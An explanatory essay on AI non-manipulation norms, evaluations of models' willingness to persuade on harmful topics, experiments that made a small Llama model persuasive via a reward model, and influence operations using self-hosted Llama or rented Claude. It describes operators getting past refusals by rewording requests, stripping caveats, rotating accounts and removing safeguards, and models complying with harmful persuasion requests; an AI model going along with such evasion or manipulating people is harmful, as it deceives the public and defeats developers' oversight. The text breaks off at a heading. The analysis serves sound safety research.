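# AI non-manipulation norms and the speakers they do not bind

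## Which AI speakers are bound not to manipulate

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which learn patterns from enormous collections of text and use them to write new text. People ask chatbots about symptoms, savings and political candidates, and the answers change some minds. Several of the companies that build the models have therefore adopted non-manipulation norms, which forbid an AI system to change people's beliefs or choices by deceiving them or exploiting their psychological weaknesses.

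A non-manipulation norm binds only the company that adopts it. An AI system is a bound speaker if its developer has adopted such a norm and trains or monitors the system to follow it. An unbound speaker is any AI system, or any person or organization using one, that no such norm effectively constrains. A reader can encounter both kinds in one day, usually without knowing which is which.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

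*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024), written largely at Google DeepMind, uses persuasion as the umbrella term for influence on a person's beliefs or actions that they could, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief.

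Suppose someone on a chatbot's free plan asks whether to upgrade to the paid one, and mentions that money is tight. If the chatbot compares both plans with what the person needs and recommends one, it persuades rationally. If it dwells on a discount that ends tonight and on how much people regret missing out, it manipulates, even though the discount does end tonight. If it falsely warns that the free plan will close next month, it deceives. If it lists every true drawback of the free plan but omits that the plan would meet the person's needs, it palters, which means it misleads by selecting and arranging true statements.

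Real conversations can mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session, and they concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert. A developer who trains a model never to manipulate is therefore training it to make a distinction that the people who define manipulation cannot always make.

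### The marketplace of ideas

The traditional argument for letting unreliable speakers talk, known as the marketplace of ideas, is that open competition among speakers tends to bring audiences closer to the truth. John Stuart Mill made the classic case in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that a silenced opinion may be true, or partly true, and that even a correct opinion becomes dogma if nobody has to defend it. The market metaphor comes mostly from Oliver Wendell Holmes, a US Supreme Court justice, who wrote in a 1919 dissent that the best test of truth is an idea's power to win acceptance in competition with others. Mill did not think truth wins automatically. He thought it sentimental to believe that truth has any special power against persecution, and hoped only that people would keep rediscovering a suppressed truth until it survived.

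The argument holds only if audiences hear more than one side and can, on average, tell a better argument from a worse one. Speakers can be biased or wrong, but they have to say things a rival can answer. A rival can answer a false statistic, but has much less to rebut when a message works because the listener is lonely or afraid of missing out.

Both assumptions are weaker when the speaker is a chatbot. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a chatbot can adjust its approach to each reply and can influence someone over a long exchange in steps too small to notice, and that humans review almost none of these conversations. A newspaper's critics can read the newspaper, but nobody else is present in a private chat, so the competing speaker Mill and Holmes relied on may never learn that there was anything to contest. Non-manipulation norms try to prevent the speaker from manipulating in the first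 place, one developer at a time.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has the stricter text. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic trains its models toward. Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive" the people it talks to, which rules out even the white lie about liking a gift. The ban also covers paltering, since it includes deception through technically true statements, selective emphasis and misleading framing. To change minds, Claude may use only "legitimate epistemic actions": evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. Honesty is not one of the document's hard constraints, the few things Claude must never do, but Anthropic wants it to work almost like one. This is partly because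 Claude talks to so many people that nudging each of them could shift a whole society, and a lie that seems kind in one conversation can damage trust in all the others.

The norm applies only to sincere assertions, meaning first-person claims that something is true. A persuasive essay that a user requests is a performance, so Claude can write it without holding the view. A campaign volunteer can likewise ask for a one-sided leaflet, and Claude can write it without breaking the honesty rules. Those rules don't protect the people who later read the leaflet, because they have never talked to Claude. Whether Claude should help a user mislead someone else is a question of harm avoidance, which Claude decides case by case by weighing harms and benefits.

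OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a longer rulebook, the *Model Spec* (2025). It includes a red line against using OpenAI's models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. The model must never steer a user toward "an agenda of its own", and steering includes psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis. Because this rule specifies the model's own agenda, it does not cover one that a customer supplies. The rule against lying is a default that a developer or user can override with an explicit instruction, and OpenAI permits most persuasion on request.

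Both companies discuss a business that builds a product on someone else's model, gives it an invented name and prefers not to reveal the supplier, and their answers differ. Anthropic lets Claude appear as "Aria from TechCorp" and decline to confirm or deny what Aria runs on, but Claude may never directly deny being Claude. In OpenAI's example, a developer wants a bot named Fred to deflect questions about whether it runs on GPT-4. In the answer that OpenAI marks as compliant, Fred says it isn't sure. Fred's answer matters little, but the same permission also covers more consequential cases. In another example from the document, a developer has the bot argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI relies on its usage policies to address deceptive uses of that freedom, and it can act against the developer's account under those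 policies.

OpenAI holds its own products to a stricter standard. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment never to use hidden system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity, and an intention to optimize responses for the user's benefit rather than for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. The Spec changes often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update on August 18, 2026 that dealt with teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own limits, but they list no change to the rules on manipulation.

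Each company writes its own rule, trains its models to follow it and judges whether they do. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and has committed to disclosing where Claude's behavior departs from it, for example in its models' system cards. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec, tests them on a published set of scenarios and polices customers by monitoring them. It says its production models do not yet fully match the Spec. The European Union's legal ban on some manipulative AI is the main exception to this self-policing.

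Both texts leave some models out. The constitution covers "mainline, general-access" Claude models, and Anthropic says that some specialized models do not fully fit it. OpenAI wants its publicly deployed models to comply but sees a use for unrestricted versions in safety testing. In August 2025, OpenAI also released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b for teams that want to run and customize models on their own infrastructure. However those models behaved at release, OpenAI cannot monitor them once someone downloads them.

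### How large developers differ in practice

A written norm is only a statement of intent. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, has tested whether models will, when instructed to, try to talk a person into something harmful. Models that refuse nearly every direct request for help with a crime often complied when asked to persuade someone else to commit it.

The Attempt to Persuade Eval, the test in *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), uses 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories. Two categories are harmless facts and harmless opinions, such as that cake is better than pie. Three others are controversial political questions, conspiracy theories, and claims that would weaken human control over AI. The last covers indisputably harmful topics: physical violence, human trafficking, mass murder, torture and the sexual assault of minors.

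For each statement, the model under test is told to persuade a second model, GPT-4o, which plays a person who starts out disagreeing, with a belief between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale. They talk for three rounds. GPT-4o also judges whether each message was an attempt to persuade, while a separate check identifies refusals. The test doesn't measure whether the persuasion works. Trying such arguments on real people would be unethical, and an argument that fails on one listener may succeed on another, especially when a machine can easily repeat it to thousands.

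Kowal and colleagues had three researchers label a sample of messages, and the judge agreed with the majority 84% of the time, and 77% on the harmful topics. The judge could not grade how hard a model was trying, so the test records only a yes or no. Errors on that scale would obscure a difference of a few points between two models, but the observed differences were much larger.

In the 2025 round, Claude 4 Opus attempted persuasion in around 30% of the indisputably harmful cases, and GPT-4o in most of them. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, repeated the test in February 2026 with newer models. The rate fell to near zero for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but rose to about 90% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro complied without a jailbreak (a trick to get around a model's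 safeguards).

That 90% rate depends partly on the settings. When Gemini 3 Pro did more reasoning before it answered, its rate dropped to about 25%, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero either way. The standard prompt also calls the exchange a research study and tells the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, which may invite compliance. Without those two sentences, Gemini 3 Pro still made the attempt 75% of the time. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash did so less often than the Pro model, and over the preceding year the rate for Gemini Pro had risen and fallen between releases with no trend. It seems more likely that nobody was keeping the behavior consistent than that there was a policy of permitting it. Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro also recorded a greater propensity to manipulate. It found no evidence that the model had become better at it, though Kowal and colleagues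 reply that the error bars were too wide to tell.

Despite their good scores, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15 to 20% of requests on conspiracy theories and on undermining human control. These topics probably matter more for public debate than the extreme ones, since propagandists promote conspiracy theories far more often than torture. The constitution seems to forbid Claude from arguing a user into a false conspiracy theory at an operator's request, although Anthropic published that document after it released Claude Opus 4.5. The test also measures willingness to persuade by any means, honest or not, so a model could score high by making honest arguments for a bad cause.

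These results date from early 2026, and developers have been replacing the models tested. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, a month after the follow-up appeared. Gemini's rate changed so much between versions that it would be rash to assume a new model will score the same as its predecessor. The results do show that a developer can reduce compliance with the worst requests to nearly zero, and that a large, well-funded developer may still not have done so. In February 2026, someone whose manipulative prompt GPT-5.1 refused could have taken it to Gemini 3 Pro. Switching from a provider that refuses to one that does not is called displacement.

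### The speakers outside the norms

Google at least controls the models it serves and can retrain them. Nobody has that control over an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the parameters and anyone can then run and retrain it without the developer's oversight. Some open-weight models behave well as released. In the 2025 tests, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B refused almost every request on trafficking, violence and torture, and was more cautious than GPT-4o. But anybody can download the weights and train the good behavior away, as Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* observes.

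The best open-weight models are about six months behind the best closed ones, according to Astral Codex Ten, which says the gap has held for several years. This is an essayist's estimate, not a measurement. Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, from August 2026, credits the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 with "frontier-level performance", which would mean an even smaller gap, at least on the day of release. On either account, someone can now run a model as capable as the best closed models of spring 2026 on private hardware, where no company can monitor or recall it. Both sources are describing general ability, and persuasion may require much less of it.

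Other unbound speakers are organizations with their own aims. An influence operation, which is a coordinated attempt to shift opinion while hiding who is speaking or why, can run an open-weight model or disguise its requests to a provider that would otherwise refuse them. Companion apps and social media feeds are seldom designed to change anyone's politics, but many use engagement optimization, which means training a system or ranking its content to increase clicks, replies, time spent or return visits. Such a system can learn to exploit loneliness or outrage even if nobody asked it to.

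The coverage gap is the share of AI influence on an audience that comes from unbound speakers. It raises the question of whether norms that bind only cooperative developers protect public debate at all. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of OpenAI's rulebook, flatly rejects the idea that capable open models make such a document irrelevant. There is a fair case for rejecting it, because if most people use a handful of big products with the default settings on, rules for those products reach most conversations. But manipulation need not be spread evenly across conversations. People who want to manipulate will use the models that let them, so a norm might cover most conversations and still miss most of the manipulation.

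It is also uncertain whether speakers who follow the norms are at a disadvantage against those who do not. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude partly because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users "will be less competitive in an open market". OpenAI means this as reassurance about restrictive apps, but the same competition could hurt honest speakers if flattery and false urgency sell. How much they lose depends partly on the truth advantage, the extra persuasive effect, if any, of arguing for a true claim over a false one. If that advantage is large, a bound speaker loses little by staying honest.

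## A small open-weight model tuned to persuade

Open-weight models widen the coverage gap only if they persuade people about as well as the models that companies supervise. The largest experiments on the question suggest that persuasion doesn't require a frontier model. If it did, a few large developers could keep the best tools from manipulators by refusing to serve them. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) made Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model small enough to run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024. The team came from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

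### How the experiments measured persuasion

The three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025. The total of 76,977 participants includes repeat participation by some of the 42,357 UK adults who took part. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant rated their agreement with a political stance, for example on housing or immigration, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with one of 19 models instructed to argue for the stance, and rated their agreement again. Some of the 707 stances were left-leaning and some were right-leaning. A conversation could last from two to ten exchanges, and averaged seven over nine minutes.

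A control group rated the same stances without hearing any argument for them. Most of its members chatted with an AI about something non-political instead. The persuasive effect is the persuaded group's average agreement after the conversation minus the control group's. If the persuaded group ends at 64 and the control group at 55, the effect is nine points. The control group is necessary because people may answer a repeated question differently even when nobody has argued with them. A nine-point effect could come from nearly everyone shifting a little or a few people shifting a lot, so it doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides.

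### Picking the best of twelve replies

Hackenburg and colleagues got the most out of Llama with a reward model, which is a second model that scores the first one's output. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, together with the person's ratings before and after.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on these conversations to predict, from a conversation so far, how persuaded the person would be. This copy was the reward model.
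3. In each new conversation, Llama wrote 12 candidate replies at every turn. (In the third experiment, which used only closed models, the number was 20.)
4. The reward model scored all the candidates, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. Once the participant answered, the process started again.

This procedure does not change Llama's parameters. The researchers also tried changing them by training Llama to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. That added only 0.3 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

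The table gives the effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured, in points relative to the control group. The last row comes from the third experiment and the others from the second.

| Model | Without reward model | With reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.8 | 12.7 |

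The small Llama gained three points, about half of its original effect. It then scored 0.4 points higher than the August 2024 GPT-4o, but the 95% confidence intervals (8.1 to 9.9 for Llama, 7.3 to 9.8 for GPT-4o) overlap almost completely, so it is safer to say that it matched GPT-4o than that it beat it. In a University of Oxford announcement, Hackenburg said such small models can be "as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". This is true of GPT-4o, but the best closed models in the same experiments were still two to three points ahead.

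The reward model is a bigger reason to doubt that a laptop is enough. Llama 3.1 8B runs on a laptop, but the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI could in principle detect and stop a customer who did the same for a propaganda campaign. A fully private operator would have to build the reward model from an open-weight model too. There is no obvious reason why that would fail, but the researchers did not try it.

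The operator would also need tens of thousands of conversations labeled with how much each person's views changed. These are expensive to collect from paid participants, although a campaign or an app with many users might be able to gather something similar from its own traffic. The UK AI Security Institute withholds most transcripts from its later persuasion experiments, partly because labeled transcripts could be used to train new persuasion models.

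But three points may be an underestimate of what the method can do. The reward model could choose only among replies that followed one assigned rhetorical strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues expect it would do better if it could also choose between strategies.

### Size, training, prompts and personal data

Bigger models were only slightly more persuasive. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in the computing power used in training was associated with 1.6 more points of persuasion. Among models that companies had trained for release, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero.

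Training after the initial stage mattered more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two are thought to be the same size. That gain is larger than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI has not disclosed exactly how it trained either version, and nothing in the data suggests that it was aiming for persuasion. A developer with a non-manipulation norm can apparently make its model much more persuasive through an ordinary product update.

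The reward model added an average of 2.3 points to the two Llama models but only 0.6 to the closed ones, possibly because a closed model's candidate replies are more alike, so the reward model has less variety to choose from.

Prompts made about as much difference, and they are free to write. Each model received one of eight instructions at random. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people's views by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Storytelling did no better than the basic instruction. Moral reframing, which ties the stance to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's own views before arguing, both did worse.

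Personal data increased persuasion the least, by an average of 0.4 points, and no method of personalization added a full point. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and some also received their age, education, party and ideology. On this evidence, fears about political microtargeting, which peaked after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, look overblown, at least for chatbots.

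These results are mixed for non-manipulation norms. An operator without much money doesn't need a giant model or a database of voters, the two most expensive things on the list. But the most effective instruction, to concentrate on facts and evidence, was the one closest to what the norms allow. The experiments didn't test whether honest methods beat manipulative ones. They compared facts with several respectable alternatives, and none of the eight prompts called for exploiting guilt, loneliness or false urgency.

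### More claims, and more false ones

Prompts that produced more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. Each extra claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions, and 75% among the models that companies had trained. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than ten otherwise.

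Many of the extra claims were wrong. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored 466,769 claims for accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. Its scores agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Over all conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under the other prompts to 62% under the information prompt. For xAI's Grok-3, it fell from 73% to 45%. The August 2024 GPT-4o, which was less persuasive than either, fell only from 90% to 84%.

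The same trade-off appeared when the researchers compared training methods. OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The reward model made the Llama models more persuasive but reduced their accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Training Llama to imitate good conversations improved its accuracy by almost five points without making it more persuasive. The researchers also looked at the 500 conversations they expected to be the most persuasive, given the model, prompt, training and personalization. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and 30% of the claims in them were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

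Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether lies persuade better by telling Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model in the experiments, to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, this instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims but did not significantly change persuasion. The estimated effect was 0.7 points smaller.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The experiment therefore compared two somewhat unreliable persuaders that differed very little in accuracy. A model that lied far more often might be more or less persuasive.

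A second analysis supports the same conclusion, though. If falsehoods were what persuaded people, then of two conditions with the same total number of claims, the one with more false claims should be more persuasive. It wasn't in any of the three experiments, and in the third it was slightly less persuasive.

The falsehoods are more likely a by-product of making many specific claims. Making many such claims is persuasive, but a model told to produce 25 of them in nine minutes may run out of facts it reliably knows and invent plausible ones. Persuasion and error therefore both rise with the number of claims, even if being false makes a claim no more persuasive. If so, an honest speaker would lose persuasive power only to the extent that checking its facts leaves it with fewer to use. Researchers can measure that loss by restricting a model to true claims.

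### Against expert humans

More recent experiments suggest that volume is also what separates AI from the best human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations. Participants chatted with either a person or a model without knowing which. The models used the information prompt in the first three experiments, which measured political attitudes.

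The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary members of the public, and the models beat the debaters by 4.6 points. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm did no better than the debaters, at 6.9 points. In the fourth experiment, canvassers from the same firm asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for years. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person over a control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence.

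The researchers let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any moment in their old conversations. After this coaching, their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which was not statistically significant.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held the models to human length and speed. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half to write each one, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. With the limits in place, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

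Participants were poor judges of the accuracy of these claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with the feeling that the other side had lied or made things up. People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This weakens the case for the marketplace of ideas, at least in a fast, one-sided chat. A speaker who invents facts therefore loses little during the conversation, even if the inventions bring no special benefit.

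The AI persuaders in these experiments were all closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, so the results don't show that an open-weight model can beat a debating champion. The tuned Llama's nine points from 2025 can't be compared directly with the debaters' 8.3, because the topics, participants and conversation lengths differed. But any model that can write 300 words in a few seconds has the same speed advantage, whoever controls it, although a smaller model probably has fewer correct facts to offer.

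The results also bear on whether following the norms makes a speaker less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.6 as consistently the best performer, despite Anthropic's strict honesty rules. Training a model to be honest evidently doesn't have to make it a weak advocate. But accuracy varied widely between models, and the experiment tested how well they argued for assigned positions, not whether they would have followed their developers' rules if a falsehood had been more persuasive.

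### Newer open-weight models

Llama 3.1 8B dates from July 2024, and far better open-weight models are now available. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a risk assessment from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers seven more recent ones, including Moonshot's Kimi-K2, Zhipu's GLM-4.7 and a large Qwen3 model from Alibaba. To measure persuasion, the researchers tested how far each of ten new models, open and closed, could shift another language model's opinions. They report that current reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, are markedly better at this than earlier generations.

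That fits the expectation that open-weight persuaders have improved since 2024, but a language model is a questionable substitute for a human listener. Its shifts in opinion can't be converted to points on the scale that Hackenburg and colleagues used. A better test would have people talk to one of these newer models paired with an open-weight reward model.

Liu and colleagues also cite usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Open models handled about a third of its traffic in late 2025. This is not an estimate of the coverage gap, because OpenRouter mainly serves software developers, but open models are clearly not a fringe product.

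### From the experiment to the real world

All the human participants were paid volunteers. In the 2025 experiments, the sample did not represent the UK population, but the results barely changed when the researchers weighted it to match the census for age, sex and education. The bigger problem is that the setting was very favorable to the persuader. Nobody interrupted, no rival replied, and the participants had agreed in advance to read.

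Much of the effect also wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again a month later, 36% of GPT-4o's original effect remained in one part of the first experiment (3.2 points, down from 8.8) and 42% in another. A 200-word message that GPT-4o wrote for people to read had a smaller effect at first, about six points, but its effect was still 3.0 points a month later. By then the conversation had almost no advantage over the message, although the estimate for the message is imprecise. An operator who cares about an election a month away might do almost as well by posting text, and it is much easier to get people to read text than to have a conversation.

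In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about politics, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on a new decision about donating to charity. The models' remaining effect is still notable for a single chat of about 14 minutes, and it is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what the researchers wanted to hear. It is unknown whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. This may matter more than any of the single-conversation results, because people do return to chatbots.

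The hardest part may be getting people to talk at all. Participants in the 2025 experiments came to the website to earn money. They could collect their fee after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, so many evidently found the conversation interesting once it started. Someone who receives an unexpected political message on their phone isn't being paid to reply, let alone to keep going for ten minutes. The models were most persuasive in long conversations packed with information, which are probably among the hardest conditions to reproduce outside a study.

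This limits unbound speakers more than bound ones. Hundreds of millions of people already open a general-purpose chatbot every week, and some ask it about politics. Anyone who downloads Llama gets a persuasive model but no audience. Reach varies much more from message to message than persuasiveness does, so an operator would often gain more from a larger audience than from a better reward model. Building that audience means going where people already read and reply, such as messaging apps and comment threads. Political campaigns and covert influence operations have reportedly begun using AI this way, holding text conversations with voters and other members of the public.

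## Influence operations on self-hosted and hosted models

Most of the influence operations that investigators have caught using AI used it to write posts and articles, and only a few used it to hold conversations. Some operators self-host, which means they run an open-weight model on servers they control. Others rent access to a hosted model such as Claude or ChatGPT, whose developer has promised to prevent manipulation. The cases known by November 2026 do not show that operators who rent do visibly worse than those who self-host, a difference we would expect if the norms were a serious obstacle. An operation's access to an audience explains its reach much better than its choice of model does.

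### CopyCop's private model

CopyCop, which some researchers call Storm-1516, is a Russian network of websites that pose as news outlets. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, attributes more than 300 sites set up in 2025 to the network, including 94 aimed at Germany and at least 141 posing as French media. The company thinks John Mark Dougan, a former US sheriff's deputy who lives in Russia, very likely runs the sites. Dougan has support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

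On an ordinary day the sites publish real news that a language model has rewritten. Now and then one of them runs a fabricated story, backed by a forged document, a deepfake or an interview with a fake whistleblower, and pro-Russian influencers spread it. In July 2025, for instance, a site impersonating France's public broadcaster claimed that the French government had sold its stake in the energy company EDF to a Ukrainian deputy prime minister. Of 35 sites aimed at American readers, 29 had carried no such story when Recorded Future examined them. They were republishing rewritten news, which makes a site look established by the time the operators need it. (The articles may also be meant for chatbots that search the web, an aim Dougan has described in public.)

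One cluster of nine sites posed as a fictitious fact-checking organization called Truefact. Some of them published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which the network had never used before. A language model lets the operators add a language like Swahili without hiring anyone who writes it. In July 2025, a contributor to another Russian disinformation outlet used Truefact's French site to publish a translated story alleging that Moldova's government was rigging an election. A reader checking that story could therefore have found it on what looked like a fact-checker's website.

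The evidence that CopyCop hosts its own models comes partly from Dougan. At a Moscow roundtable in January 2025, he complained that "right now there are no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news". He said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to retrain Western models on, and mentioned a version of Meta's Llama without safeguards. In a later French television interview, his screen showed a script calling software that runs language models locally. A server linked to him also hosted a login page for a chat program that people often use with local models.

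One article also included a stray sentence in which the model gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2023. From this and Dougan's remarks, Recorded Future infers that CopyCop uses one of two popular versions of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters and no safeguards. The exact version is a guess, since the closest match has a documented cutoff of March 2023 and models often misstate their own cutoffs. The evidence that CopyCop hosts its own model is much stronger. If the guess is right, the model is about the same size as the Llama model that Hackenburg and colleagues made as persuasive as GPT-4o, although CopyCop uses its model to rewrite articles, not to argue with people.

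The *Washington Post* and the US Treasury have reported that the GRU pays for Dougan's model servers. In November 2026, hackers published data from his devices that supports part of this account. According to *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026), the data confirms that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise financed Dougan's work. It also shows that Yuri Khoroshevsky, whom earlier press reports place in a GRU sabotage unit, regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for the fake websites in 2022 and 2023. Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, so those payments can't have been for servers running it.

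*„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026), a longer German account of the same leak, reports that the leaked data includes a simulation of the program Dougan built to spread disinformation articles in bulk with AI. The journalists checked samples of the data, and one person confirmed sending an email that appears in it. The operation seems to have been cheap. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026), also based on the leak, describes Dougan complaining about meager earnings and says he did the work for almost no money.

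Self-hosting lowers the quality of the output. In June 2025, a CopyCop site called Silver City News ran an "exclusive" about an enormous Russian attack being planned on Ukraine. The article ended with a note from the model saying its rewrite aimed to be clear and concise. Other pages contained text left over from failed attempts to get the model to produce a structured format. Recorded Future points out that removing a model's safeguards can make it worse at following instructions, and thinks this makes such mistakes harder for the network to avoid.

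But two other Russian networks spread the Silver City story anyway, and CopyCop has kept going, so clumsy text mainly helps the people who investigate the network. Hock reports that in 2026 CopyCop tried to stir up voters before two German state elections.

### Renting Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude. One, run by the French digital advertising agency LKM Company, resembled CopyCop but used a better model. It had about 70 fake news sites, a matching X account for each, and more than 250 other X accounts that commented on the articles. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

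The agency used Claude to write original articles and to rewrite real ones with a slant chosen for each country and political side. It sometimes had the same story slanted in opposite directions for different audiences. Anthropic concluded that the agency supported whichever side was paying, but could not confirm who the customers were. One of them may have had a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, since 318 articles were about Congo and typically supported its government.

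Anthropic mentions no refusals in this case. Each request probably looked like ordinary editing, because newspapers also ask for stories to be rewritten for a certain length and readership. The deception lay in the invented bylines and the hidden owner, which may never be visible to a model that handles one article at a time. Claude's honesty rules don't cover text written for a user to publish, so Claude has to weigh the possible harm instead. That is hard when an operator divides a campaign into thousands of small writing jobs, because each job contains very little evidence of harm.

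Renting a model from a developer that has a non-manipulation norm therefore doesn't bind the operator to that norm. People who read those 70 sites were reading text written by Claude, but no rule against manipulation effectively constrained what reached them. Some of the output these norms fail to cover comes from models made by the companies that wrote the norms.

In a second, more ambitious commercial operation, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company, used Claude to build a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia and sold access to it. The platform combined census data with millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies on race, religion and royalty. It managed about a thousand fake X accounts, each with a warm-up period of normal-looking activity, and let customers set how many artificial views a politician's posts should receive. It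 also ran a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, and produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups.

In the third case, four people used Claude as a kind of assistant editor for Russian state media, including RT and several branches of Sputnik. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova turned local news and opposition posts into Russian-language articles, and spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of September 2025. An employee of another state outlet had Claude write tickers, captions and voiceover scripts, and at least one of these went on air. The outlets already had editors and an audience, so Claude mainly let each employee produce more.

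### Refusals, rewording and bans

Claude did refuse some requests. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used it to write daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station created by the Wagner mercenary group. When the operator wanted to name real people as militants to provoke action by the security forces, Claude refused, and the operator switched to attributing the material to anonymous sources. When Claude pointed out that a scheme for scoring the station's staff gave weight to their politics, the operator gave the criterion a neutral label and kept using it.

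The Malaysian project followed a similar pattern. Claude identified one dossier as material for political defamation and objected to language that openly described a psychological operation. The operator negotiated milder wording and, in Anthropic's judgment, kept building toward the same capability. In one of the Russian state-media cases, Claude flagged claims as unverified, and the operator told it to remove the caveats and present everything as confirmed.

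These refusals all depended on the request revealing its purpose. An operator can learn which words trigger a refusal and remove them, which is easy because Claude often explains its objection. Rewording may have made some of the output milder, or it may only have hidden the purpose from the model without changing the result.

Bans are more disruptive, because the operator loses the account along with any instructions and files stored in it. Anthropic banned the accounts in all nine cases and often shared identifying details with other companies, which can remove the associated websites and social media profiles that Anthropic can't remove itself. Anthropic also tends to act after much of the writing is done. The LKM sites were publishing coordinated articles by September 11, 2025, nearly three months before the earliest disruptions in Anthropic's report.

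Determined operators also come back. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to generate at least 300 fabricated news stories for rural supporters of the Awami League, a party then out of power. Anthropic expects further attempts and has built detectors for them. It says it stopped the LKM operation before the sites could build a real audience, but most influence operations never find one, so it is hard to know how much the ban prevented.

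### How far the operations reached

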